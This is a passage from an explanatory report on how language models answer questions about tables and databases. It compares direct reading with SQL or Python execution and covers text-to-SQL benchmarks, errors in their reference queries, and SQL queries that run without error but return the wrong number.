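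That separate test also included an upper bound, which counts a question as solved if any of the routes gets it right. On the longer tables, GPT-4o-mini solved 58.1% of the questions by reading and 54.7% by reduction, and the upper bound was 69.1%, so 14.4% of the questions were solved only by reading and 11.0% only by reduction. A system that always picked the right route would gain 11 points over reading alone but still get 30.9% of the questions wrong. The upper bound is somewhat inflated because it counts answers that were right by luck.

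Models are poor at making this choice themselves. When GPT-4o-mini picked the route before answering, it scored 60.4% on the longer tables, far below the upper bound, and 66.8% on BirdQA, less than using SQL every time (69.7%). Running several routes and letting the model select among the answers scored 62.0% on the longer tables and 69.0% on BirdQA, but used about four times as many tokens as a single route.

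TableRoute selects the method instead of leaving the choice to the model. It uses execution when the table doesn't fit, and otherwise chooses between reading and reduction based on the table's length and whether the question requires steps such as sorting or totalling. The limits come from earlier tests of each model. A simpler rule based only on length does almost as well. With GPT-5-mini, it scored 68.5% on the longer tables, compared with 69.6% for TableRoute and an upper bound of 76.2%.

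### Newer models

The main results come from three 2024 models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Models have since become much better at arithmetic, so they may also have become better at reading tables.

*FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen et al., 2026) tested how well models read 24 spreadsheets, modeled on those of private equity funds and pasted in as text. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, though the marking could accept numbers up to 5% off. The average for all ten model configurations was 86.2% on the easiest file and 48.6% on the largest, which listed 152 companies. Those averages include some old models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they understate what the newer ones can do. The paper did not test models that could run code.

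Roy Choudhury and colleagues compared both designs using a single 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a table of 159 clinical trial records. Each of their 1,500 questions required the model to select certain trials and then work out a fact about them that was not in the table. The model missed about one relevant record in ten when it read the whole table, and fewer than one in a hundred when it wrote a query to select the trials. Writing queries also raised the share of questions for which it selected exactly the right set from 46.1% to 84.3%, although about a tenth of the records the queries returned did not belong.

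Their system also differs from plain reading in other ways, so the researchers ran a test on 304 of the questions that changed only the selection step. When the model, rather than a query, selected the trials, the share of answers with every row correct fell from 66.8% to 37.8%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably read this table better than Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model. Still, the whole table took up fewer than 30,000 tokens, so the input limit did not cause the missed records.

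GPT-5, from 2025, also did better with code. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), it scored 59.2% on 199 *Oolong* questions when given the whole text, while a coding agent based on it scored 71.8%. Part of the gap is because some of the texts were millions of tokens long, more than GPT-5 can take in.

### SQL or Python

The choice of programming language can matter as much as whether a model reads a table or runs code on it. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 145 questions about government data, once in SQL and once in Python. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 54.5% right in Python and 24.1% in SQL, and GPT-4o got 30.3% in Python and 14.5% in SQL.

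The SQL queries had more syntax errors than the Python code and more often used the wrong column. The format of the data probably also made SQL harder to use. The data came from files on public websites, not from a maintained database, and some files stored numbers as text with commas ("1,234,567") or wrote the day before the month in dates. In Python, a model can clean up such values step by step with ready-made functions, while in SQL it usually has to do the cleaning within the query. Even in Python, such conversions accounted for 23.2% of Gemini's errors.

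The test may also have favored Python. The reference answers came from Python programs that people had checked and corrected, and some questions asked for the answer in a Python format. Answers had to match exactly, so a correct SQL result in a different form could have counted as wrong. The gap would probably be much smaller for a database like the shop's, where every column has a suitable type.

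Hasegawa and colleagues also found that a model doesn't write better code when it sees more of the table. On the full set of 211 questions, Gemini scored 30.8% with the schema and the first ten rows, and 27.5% with up to 200 rows. A compact summary of each column, such as a list of the categories in a text column, raised the score to 36.0%.

### Tables with altered facts

A model can sometimes answer a question about a well-known table without using the table, because the same facts were in its training data. To find out how often this happens, researchers change some of the facts in the table and check whether the model's answers change to match.

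Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, did this with tables of athletes' medals from Wikipedia. A typical question asks how old Michael Phelps was when he won his most recent Olympic silver medal. They tested GPT-4o with several methods, including these three:

| Method | Original facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, with the table in the prompt | 69.9% | 48.5% |
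| Python program, with the table in the prompt | 56.4% | 47.1% |
| SQL query, with only the schema in the prompt | 71.6% | 68.7% |

The original and altered sets had different numbers of questions, so one may have been somewhat harder. But SQL lost only 3 points, which suggests that the difference in difficulty was small and that most of the 21-point drop for chain of thought came from the model recalling facts instead of reading them from the table.

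Writing a program did not fully solve the problem. In the Python method, the model copied values from the prompt into the program, and it could write a date it remembered instead of the one in the table. Python then calculated correctly with the wrong date. The SQL query took its values directly from the database, and the model never saw them. Code therefore protects against this error only if it reads the data from the source.

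The same test shows that length matters even when tables are fairly short. On small tables, which averaged 54 words, chain of thought and SQL both scored about 74%. On large ones, which averaged only 349 words, chain of thought fell to 56.1% and SQL scored 72.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow altered tables more closely.

A model may have memorized public tables, which casts doubt on tests of reading that use them. The short tables on which models did better by reading directly than by running code came from Wikipedia, so some of the right answers may have come from memory. Recall is less of a danger with private data, such as a small shop's orders, which no model can have memorized.

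*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) has since tested six models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked with Python on public datasets. The researchers had planted faults and patterns in the data so that knowing the original was not enough. The models correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about faults, such as which label in a column really meant "missing", but only 41.9% of the questions about how one column affects another. For the second kind, a model has to decide which columns to examine and how, even when it can run code. The score on these questions rose to 68.0% when the researchers supplied statistical summaries and fitted effects that already displayed possible patterns.

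### Questions that need a judgment on every row

Suppose the shop's orders table also had a column of customers' comments, and the owner asked how many March orders led to a complaint. No column marks complaints. A query could search the comments for the word "broken", but it would miss "the lid doesn't fit" and count "nothing broken, thank you". In *SEMA-SQL*'s (2026) tests, ordinary text-to-SQL could not handle questions that go beyond what SQL can express.

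Some databases can now call a language model from inside a query. *Sema* (2026) describes a filter that goes through a table and asks a model to answer True or False for each row. Other operations of this kind write a new value for each row, sort rows by a description, or join rows that match in meaning. According to *SemBench* (2025), Google's BigQuery and Snowflake's data platform both support such operations. The owner's question might become:

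```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE ordered_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-04-01'
  AND ask_model('Is this a complaint?', comment);
```

Here `ask_model` stands for a function whose name varies by system. The database applies the date conditions and counts the rows exactly, so the count is an executed answer. But each True or False label it counts is a stated answer from the model.

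Small error rates in the labels can add up to a large error in the count. If a fraction π of n comments are complaints, and the model recognizes a share s of the complaints but also labels a share f of the other comments as complaints, the expected count is

n × [πs + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are real complaints, and the model finds 90% of them (s = 0.90) but wrongly labels 2% of the other comments as complaints (f = 0.02). It then finds 45 real complaints and adds 19 false ones, so the query returns 64, which is 28% too high, even though the model labeled 97.6% of the comments correctly. When the items being counted are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can add more to the count than missed cases remove.

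Judging one row at a time still has advantages over reading the whole table. Each call is short, the model can't skip a row, and the database can store the labels so that someone can check a sample. The main drawback is that a million rows require a million calls. Filtering on ordinary conditions first, such as dates, reduces that number. One system tested in *SEMA-SQL* filled in the missing information for entire tables before querying them, and it ran out of time on large inputs.

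A model can also write a program that splits a long text into pieces and calls a model on each. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) tested this on a task whose answers depend on pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored at most 0.1% when it read the whole list at once and 58.0% when it used such a program.

If the model's judgment of each row follows a simple rule, a program can sometimes replace the model calls. Roy Choudhury and colleagues' system accepts such a program if its output agrees with the model's answers on sample rows, so a program that repeats the model's mistakes can pass. The system answered 1,053 of the 1,500 questions with a program it had already accepted for an earlier question, and 299 by having the model judge each row.

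Reusing a rule can also spread an error. After the researchers corrected some of its answers, the system applied a rule it had learned for one kind of question to 17 questions about a different group of drugs. Its score on those questions fell from 100% to 5.9%.

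## How often text-to-SQL gives the wrong answer

When a model writes a query, the values come straight from the database and software does the arithmetic, so most of the remaining errors are in the query itself. Researchers estimate how common these errors are by giving a system questions for which someone has already written a reference query. Reported error rates range from about 6% to more than 95%. Most of that spread comes from differences between databases and models, but some comes from mistakes in the reference queries.

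### From the question to a result

Most text-to-SQL systems work in stages. The first stage, *schema linking*, picks out the tables and columns needed to answer the question. A question about the shop's March takings needs the orders table and its amount, status and ordered_at columns. The shop could skip this stage because its whole schema fits in a few lines, but a large organization's database can have thousands of columns. A simple linker keeps every table that shares a word with the question. A more flexible one turns the question and a description of each table into *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then keeps the tables whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

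The model then writes a query using the remaining part of the schema. Its prompt may also contain notes about the data and a few solved examples similar to the new question. Software runs the query and passes any error message from the database back to the model, which tries to repair the query, usually up to two or three times.

Many systems add a selection stage that uses a form of majority voting. The model writes several queries for the same question, and the software groups them by result and selects one from the largest group. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) generates up to 32 queries per question.

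In *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, Beskorovainyi (2026) measured what each stage contributes, using open models on 1,534 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Repair was the only stage that helped consistently. It added 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the Qwen and Llama models and used 1.1 to 1.5 times as many tokens. Repair starts only when a query fails, so it misses a query that leaves out `status = 'paid'` but runs normally.

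Schema linking never raised accuracy significantly, and the word-matching linker lowered it by 4.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B. That linker kept 94.0% of the needed tables, and the embedding-based one kept 96.5%. Once a linker drops a needed table, the later stages can't write the right query. Five of the 11 databases also had at most six tables, so there was little to gain from narrowing them down. With hundreds of tables, the schema may not fit in the prompt, and linking is then necessary despite the risk of dropping a needed table.

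In Beskorovainyi's test of one model, choosing among five queries used five times the tokens and changed accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. However, voting among nine queries per question raised the accuracy of another system, *MCI-SQL* (2026), from 72.0% to 74.5%.

Some newer systems drop the fixed stages. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.6 to explore the database before writing its final query. The model can run trial queries and look at the results for up to five rounds.

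### What counts as a right answer

To mark an answer, a benchmark's software runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions on which they match:

execution accuracy = questions with matching results ÷ all questions

A query that fails to run or takes too long counts as wrong. BIRD's official scoring program treats each result as a set of rows, so it ignores row order and duplicates.

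This rule can pass a wrong query. Suppose someone asks for the region of each paid order in the shop's table. The right query returns North and South. A query that forgets to exclude refunds returns North, South and North, which is the same set, so it passes. Beskorovainyi first used a stricter rule that counted repeated rows. Switching to the official rule raised the scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points, more than repair had added.

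A wrong query can also return the same result as the reference query by coincidence. In an example from Zhu and Choi, the reference query averaged a customer's order totals, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item. To measure how often this happens, Zhu and Choi used a program that searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. It found one for an average of 32.8% of the queries that had passed during a training run.

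Each of these queries returned the right result on the data at hand, so that figure doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. Some of the databases that the program constructed may also be unlike any that would occur in practice. The figure is more relevant to someone who saves a query and runs it again next month.

Strict matching can also mark a correct answer wrong. Sarı (2026), in *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, compared eight models' answers to a question asking which state Mercer University is in. Four returned only "Georgia" and passed. Two returned Georgia along with the university's name and city, and failed because of the extra columns. The last two failed correctly, because they searched for any name containing "Mercer" and also returned a community college in New Jersey.

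### Four benchmarks

The most widely cited benchmarks differ mainly in how closely their databases resemble those of a real organization.

| Benchmark | Databases | Questions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 20 in the development set | 1,034 for development, 2,147 for testing | Joining tidy, well-organized tables |
| BIRD | 95, with 33.4 GB of data | 12,751, including 1,534 for development | Messy values and specialist terms |
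| Spider 2.0 | An average of 812 columns each in the Snow version | 547 | Very wide schemas and long queries |
| BEAVER | Private data warehouses with 97, 366 and 349 tables | 621 in the test described below | Large, untidy private schemas |

Developers can see a benchmark's development questions and tune their systems on them, but BIRD keeps another 1,789 questions hidden for its official test. BIRD questions can also come with hints about the data, such as that a condition on loans refers to accounts of the type "OWNER". The benchmark's own page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists ChatGPT's March 2023 scores as 39.3% with hints and 26.8% without. In a test by Sarı, hints raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, from 67.5% to 76.2%. Scores with hints overstate accuracy for many real uses, since a shop owner asking about takings, for example,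 doesn't explain how the table records refunds.

Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, ran one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on three of the benchmarks, which makes it easier to see how much the databases matter. The table includes two of the systems they built around the model. DAIL-SQL adds similar solved questions to the prompt and calls the model once. MAC-SQL calls the model two to five times to select tables, write the query and repair it.

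| System | Spider | BIRD | BEAVER, right tables supplied | BEAVER, system finds the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL | 78.7% | 50.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| MAC-SQL | 74.0% | 53.5% | 12.7% | 3.7% |

Even with the right tables, columns and join keys in the prompt, both systems got almost nine in ten BEAVER questions wrong, so finding the right tables is not the only difficulty. In that setting, 63.6% of MAC-SQL's answers were *silent errors*, queries that ran and returned a wrong result with no sign of failure, while 2.7% had syntax errors.

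GPT-5-mini did no better on BEAVER, scoring from 3.5% to 10.3%. Both models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these results show how much harder BEAVER is than Spider, but not how well the best current models would do on it.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

On BIRD's hidden questions, where data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, GPT-4 scored 54.9% in July 2023, and a system built on GPT-4o reached 71.8% a year later. Google Cloud has since announced 76.13% in the track for single models, which restricts the software that developers may add around the model. In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took first place with 80.04%. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* puts GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. The best of these scores rose from ChatGPT's 39.3% by more than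 32 points in 16 months, then by only 8 in almost two years.

Sarı's comparison from November 2026 covers newer models. For each question, 83 models had to choose one of 11 BIRD databases and query it without hints. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 86.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 78.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 65.1%. Each model's score leaves out the questions for which it chose the wrong database, so the scores don't all cover the same questions. Of the 523 questions with a usable reference query, Opus 5.5 answered 444 correctly and Fable 5.2 answered 446, so the two are practically equal. The models also ran in different software, which may explain part of the gaps.

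Leading systems score above 90% on Spider, so it no longer distinguishes them well. Scores on Spider 2.0 are much lower. Zhu and Choi trained a 235-billion-parameter model that got 37.0% on the 135 questions that use SQLite, a small database system. It got 55.6% on the Snow version, which uses the Snowflake data platform, when it could choose from 128 queries per question. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite* lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% on another version. Interfaze ranks its own model first, at 52.9%, which is a reason not to rely on the ranking, but the scores are consistent with the other results.

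### Faults in the reference queries

All these scores depend on the reference queries being right. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, an audit by Jin and Zhu (2026) of the University of Illinois, shows that many are not. They found faults in 263 of the 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the development set, and in 76 of the 121 examples (62.8%) with public reference queries in the Snow version of Spider 2.0.

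In the audit, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model first tried out queries on each database and wrote a report on each example. Two researchers independently checked every example the agent flagged, and the team discussed any disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same kinds of mistake in other examples. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty examples the company Arcwise had found earlier. They did not check every unflagged example, so some faults may remain.

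The faults fall into four kinds. An example can have more than one kind, so the columns add up to more than 263 and 76.

| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't fit the wording of the question | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or schema | A query about schools also covers school districts | 152 | 44 |
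| The query or hint gets the subject matter wrong | A hint equates "K-12" with grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| The question has several reasonable readings | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

The K-12 example asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The hint equates those grades with K-12, and the reference query ranks the schools by K-12 enrollment. But K-12 includes kindergarten, so the query counts children the question leaves out. A system that follows the hint repeats this mistake and is marked correct, while one that excludes kindergarten answers the question as worded and is marked wrong only if a different school then ranks first.

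The share of faulty examples is therefore higher than the share of wrongly marked answers. Some of the faults are also ambiguous questions whose reference query follows one sensible reading. The Spider 2.0 figure applies to the reference queries as of August 2025. The benchmark's developers updated them that October, after the audit.

To see how much the faults matter, Jin and Zhu drew 100 examples at random from BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six examples, they also changed the data so that wrong queries would no longer return the right answer by coincidence. One of those databases stores lap times from car races as text, which sorts character by character, so 11 minutes comes before 2 minutes. A query that sorted the text still found the slowest lap until they added an 11-minute lap.

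They then tested 16 open-source systems on both versions of the 100 examples. Twelve improved and four got worse. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh.

Many of these changes depend on the word `DISTINCT`, which tells a database to count each value only once. On the shop's joined table, where order 1 appears twice, `COUNT(order_id)` returns 4, while `COUNT(DISTINCT order_id)` returns the true number of orders, 3. In five of the corrected examples, BIRD's annotators had forgotten `DISTINCT`, so CHESS was marked wrong for including it. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier and shorter account of the audit by Jin, Choi and colleagues, reports that OpenSearch-SQL also forgot it in four of these examples and was marked correct.

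Systems may pick up such habits from BIRD's training examples, which have the same faults. Zhu and Choi had experts check about 2,500 of these examples, and the experts corrected 52.1% of the reference queries. A model trained on uncorrected examples used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that required it. Training on the corrected examples raised Kimi K2.6's accuracy on corrected test questions by 5 to 7 points, while training on the original examples lowered it by about as much.

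Jin and Zhu also compared the systems' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 uncorrected examples had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represented the full set well. The same ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected examples, which could easily be due to chance with 16 systems. This figure is rough because each question is worth a full point, so systems with similar scores easily change places. Still, a correlation this low gives little reason to choose a system by its position on the uncorrected leaderboard.

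### What faulty references do to a score

A reported score differs from the true one in two ways:

reported accuracy = true accuracy − right answers marked wrong + wrong answers marked right

The corrections changed the marks on an average of 24.4 of a system's 100 answers, 16.4 from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. If the corrected marks are true, about one in four of the original marks was wrong, but the original score was only 8.4 points too low on average because the errors partly cancelled out.

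However, not all of these were marking errors. Where Jin and Zhu had reworded a question, the systems were answering a clearer question the second time. Of the 26 answers that CHESS gained, 12 followed a change to the reference query alone, and the other 14 also involved changes to the question or hint. CHESS lost four answers through corrections. Together, these gains and losses should have brought its score to 84%, but it scored 81%, so it must have lost another three answers on uncorrected questions. Differences of this size are common between runs. When Beskorovainyi gave models the same prompts twice, the mark changed on up to 3.7% of the questions.

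Faulty references can also put a worse system ahead of a better one. Suppose that 20% of the reference queries return a wrong result, so that a perfect system would score 80%. System A answers 90% of all questions correctly and never makes the same mistake as the annotators. It passes only where the reference is sound, so it scores 0.90 × 80% = 72%. System B answers 85% of the questions with sound references correctly. On the others, it repeats the annotators' mistake half the time and is right the other half. Its score is 0.85 × 80% + 0.50 × 20% = 78%. B's true accuracy is also 78%, so it scores 6 points higher than A despite being 12 points less accurate.

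The errors found in the audit may not explain why the best BIRD scores have stalled near 80%, because those scores come from the hidden questions, which the audit did not cover. People scored 92.96% on the hidden questions, so the references for those questions must be mostly sound, unless the people made the same mistakes as the annotators. The system in *LuthorSQL* (2026) scored 68.0% on the hidden questions and 59.4% on the development set. Either fewer errors or easier questions in the hidden set would explain that gap.

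The marking method can affect a score more than the choice of model. In Sarı's comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 211 of 679 questions under strict matching, or 31.1%. A panel of five models judged 236 of the full set of 759 reference queries to be broken, and leaving those out raised Sonnet 5's score to 38.5%. A separate jury of three models then reviewed Sonnet 5's failures across all 679 questions. It accepted 154 answers as equivalent to the reference and judged another 117 to be right and the reference wrong, which brought the score to 71.0%. That figure may be too high, since the jury reviewed only failures and could make mistakes.

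### What extra model calls cost

Systems that call the model more often take longer and cost more, but they are not always more accurate. On BIRD, Akbaş and colleagues found that a system that calls the model once took 1.6 seconds and about 600 tokens per question. DIN-SQL, which makes four calls, took 27 seconds and 3,900 tokens and was less accurate. On BEAVER, with the right tables supplied, MAC-SQL took 59 seconds and scored 12.7%, while the single-call system took 17 seconds and scored 11.4%. When the systems had to find the tables themselves, MAC-SQL took almost three minutes, used five times as much energy as the single-call system, and scored lower.

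Schema length can affect the price more than the number of calls does. With GPT-5-mini, a single call cost 0.016 cents on Spider and about 0.5 cents on BEAVER, where the prompt had to include 15 tables. MAC-SQL, which makes several calls, cost about 0.7 cents on the same questions.

Stronger models cost more, but still only cents per question, which will matter less to most businesses than a three-minute wait or a wrong number. Sarı's full run with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $88.66, or about 12 cents for each of the 759 questions. Gemini 3 Flash cost about 1 cent per question and scored 67.7%. In Zhu and Choi's tests, the most expensive system, Contextual-SQL, cost 38 cents per query and scored 79.1% on corrected BIRD questions. OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 scored 88.2% for 5.6 cents, and Zhu and Choi's own 235-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% for 0.8 cents.

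### Error rates that the evidence supports

The best evidence on clean academic questions comes from a version of BIRD Mini-Dev with corrected questions, hints and reference queries. Kimi K2.6, as trained by Zhu and Choi, answered 93.8% of the questions correctly with one query per question, an error rate of 6.2% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 9%). Choosing from 16 queries raised accuracy to 94.2%. The model scored 93.0% on a version that kept the faults in the questions and hints.

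Zhu and Choi call this human-level because it matches people's score of 92.96%. The comparison is inexact because those people answered BIRD's hidden questions, not the corrected ones.

The researchers then read all the failures that remained with 16 queries, about 64 across both versions. Most came from ambiguous questions rather than incorrect queries. In 44 of them, the model had chosen a valid reading of the question that differed from the reference. On the fully corrected version, this accounts for 20 of about 29 failures, and the other nine are less than 2% of the 498 questions.

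Kimi K2.6 had trained on other questions from the same benchmark, which probably helped. OpenSearch-SQL with GPT-5.2 got 11.8% of the fully corrected questions wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12.2% wrong in Sarı's comparison without hints. A defensible estimate is therefore that strong systems get 5% to 15% of clean academic questions wrong, with systems trained on that kind of question at the lower end.

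Company databases have no test that experts have corrected as thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 5's score on Spider 2.0-Lite implies an error rate of about 50%. If faulty references caused as many right answers to be marked wrong there as they did for CHESS on BIRD, the true rate would be about 30%. A range of 30% to 50% is a reasonable estimate for a capable 2026 model on a large warehouse that nobody has prepared for it, but a rough one, because it is based on a single model and a correction from another benchmark. The strongest models may do considerably better, since Opus 5.5 was far ahead of Sonnet 5 in Sarı's comparison. The error rates of 87% and more on BEAVER come from small or older models.

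Real users also ask vague questions and change them as they go. *BIRD-INTERACT* tests this with 600 tasks in which the model must clarify an ambiguous request and then handle a follow-up. GPT-5 (2025) completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another.

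## Queries that run without error and return the wrong number

A wrong query is far more likely to run normally and return a wrong result than to stop with an error message. In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of CodeS, a model trained to write SQL. Of its 667 wrong queries on the BIRD benchmark, 658 (98.7%) were valid SQL that didn't do what the question asked. On the Spider benchmark, the count was 168 of 170.

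### What a database can check

Before a database runs a query, it checks that the query follows SQL syntax, that the tables and columns exist, and that the operations suit the data types. It never receives the user's question, so it cannot check whether the query answers it.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the students who have no friends. The correct query uses `EXCEPT`, which removes from one list everyone who also appears in another. The model instead writes `INTERSECT`, which keeps only the people on both lists, so the query returns the students who do have friends. Both queries are valid SQL, and someone could reasonably ask for either list.

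*TAHOE* (2026) separates syntax errors from semantic errors by how they are found. The database rejects a query with a syntax error, but finding a *semantic error*, where the query runs but returns the wrong data, requires a known right answer or a person's judgment. In one case, the model ended a query with `LIMIT 1`, which returns a single row, although the user wanted every row that tied for first place.

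A database will even run a query that makes no sense for any question. No order can meet the condition `status = 'paid' AND status = 'refunded'`, but the database accepts it and returns an empty result. A query can also find nothing because the model guessed the spelling of a value wrong. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports queries that failed this way because the model, which had not seen the data, wrote "clip" where the table had "Clip". If the shop's database distinguishes capital letters, as PostgreSQL does, a count of orders with the status "Refunded" returns 0 when the table stores "refunded". An owner who sees an empty cell may suspect a fault, but "0 refunds in March" looks like a valid result.

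### Three wrong answers to the shop's question

The shop's owner asked, "What did we take in March?", and the right answer was 160. Suppose the model leaves out the condition on the order's status:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE ordered_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-04-01';
```

The query now includes the refunded order and returns 200.

The model might instead keep that condition but join the orders to the items table, which the question doesn't require:

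```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.status = 'paid'
  AND orders.ordered_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND orders.ordered_at <  '2026-04-01';
```

Order 1 appears twice in the joined table, so the query adds 100 + 100 + 60 to get 260. *Grain Theory* (2026) calls this a *fan trap*, a join that duplicates rows and so inflates any total computed from them. If order i has the amount aᵢ and kᵢ rows in the items table, the query returns

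a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + … + aₙkₙ

instead of a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. An order with no rows in the items table has k = 0 and drops out, so the same join can also make a total too low.

The simplest repair for this question is to remove the join. *Grain Theory* recommends totaling each table to the level the question asks about before joining. `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)` is unreliable because it adds each different amount only once. It returns 160 here, but it would leave out a second paid order for 60.

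The third mistake is in the end date:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND ordered_at BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The range ends at midnight at the start of 31 March, so the query misses order 2 and returns 100.

In a busier shop, some of these errors would be much easier to notice than others. If most orders contained two products, the join would roughly double the total, and the owner would probably see that something was wrong. The midnight error would remove one day out of 31, or about 3% of the month's takings if sales were steady, and the owner could easily mistake that for a slightly slow month.

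Different mistakes can also produce the same wrong number, so the number alone isn't enough to identify the mistake. A query with both the join error and the midnight error counts order 1 twice and omits order 2. It returns 200, the same as the query that includes the refund.

People who know SQL well make these mistakes too. Jin and colleagues audited Spider 2.0's reference queries and found four that treated an end date as midnight, three that omitted a condition stated in the question, and four that multiplied rows.

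### Four kinds of silent error

Published classifications of these errors differ, but most errors fit into four broad groups.

**Wrong source or scope.** The query uses the wrong table or column, or covers the wrong rows. Including the refund and missing the last day of March are both examples. In an example from *GRIPS* (Mitra, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a question about high schools in Monterey referred to Monterey County, but the model searched the city column.

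In *How data agents fail and why its a context problem*, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks describes an agent that had to compute a rate for members of Medicare Advantage (MA). MA is the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, the US government's own health insurance for older people. The agent also included people on Original Medicare, so the rate was wrong. The SQL ran without error, and a clinical reviewer noticed the mistake only days later. Thoughtworks traced it to how the agent had matched "MA members" to the data before writing any SQL.

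**Wrong join or grouping.** The query finds the right tables but combines or divides their rows incorrectly. The fan trap adds rows, and other faulty joins drop them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants a list of all students with their grades, including students who have taken no courses. An ordinary join omits those students because they have no row in the table of grades. Grouping errors put the right amounts under the wrong headings. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for revenue by customer region but groups it by sales office.

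**Wrong calculation.** The query selects the right rows but calculates the wrong thing from them, such as a sum when the user wanted an average. Some of these errors come from database rules that a model can overlook. Suppose the owner asks what share of March orders ended in a refund, and the answer is one in three. PostgreSQL drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another, so a query that divides 1 by 3 returns 0 unless it first converts one of the numbers to a decimal.

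**Ambiguous wording.** The question has more than one reasonable meaning, and the model picks one that the user didn't intend. The word "take" could mean sales before or after refunds. If the owner had meant before refunds, the right answer would have been 200, not 160.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) discusses a BIRD question that asks how many male patients had tests between 1995 and 1997 and met certain other conditions. One query counts examinations, which makes sense for studying the hospital's workload, while another counts patients, which makes sense for studying the disease. Both return 2 on BIRD's data, so nobody who saw only the results would notice that the question was ambiguous.

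It can be hard to say whether a query is wrong or the question is ambiguous. A Spider question asks for countries with a greater surface area than "any country in Europe", and its reference query returns those larger than the smallest European country. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because they take the question to mean larger than every European country, which is the more natural reading, although "any" allows both.

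### How common each kind is

Mitra and colleagues classified every failure of a simple text-to-SQL system on 276 BIRD questions. The system wrote one query per question and got 153 wrong. They gave each failure one label, based on where the first error appeared.

| First error | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column, value, condition, table or join | 99 | 64.7% |
| Wrong operation, such as a total, ranking or comparison | 49 | 32.0% |
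| No usable query or answer | 5 | 3.3% |

The database or the software around it could have signaled a problem in only five cases. The sample had equal numbers of easy, moderate and hard questions, and the models, GPT-5-nano and Llama 3.3 70B, were weak by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer errors, and perhaps a different mix of them.

Other studies also find that choosing the right data causes more errors than calculating with it. Liu and colleagues had two doctoral students label 999 wrong queries from three systems, using nine categories and 31 subtypes. The most common errors were in choosing columns and tables, followed by errors in conditions and values. Errors in functions and in clauses such as grouping and sorting were less common.

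The most common type of error also varies with the database software. *UniQL* (2026) tested the same kind of task in several dialects, the versions of SQL that different databases use. In T-SQL, the dialect of Microsoft's SQL Server, wrong values and conditions accounted for 44.7% of 671 failures and faulty query logic for 20.7%. For Drill, a system that runs SQL directly on files, faulty logic was the largest group.

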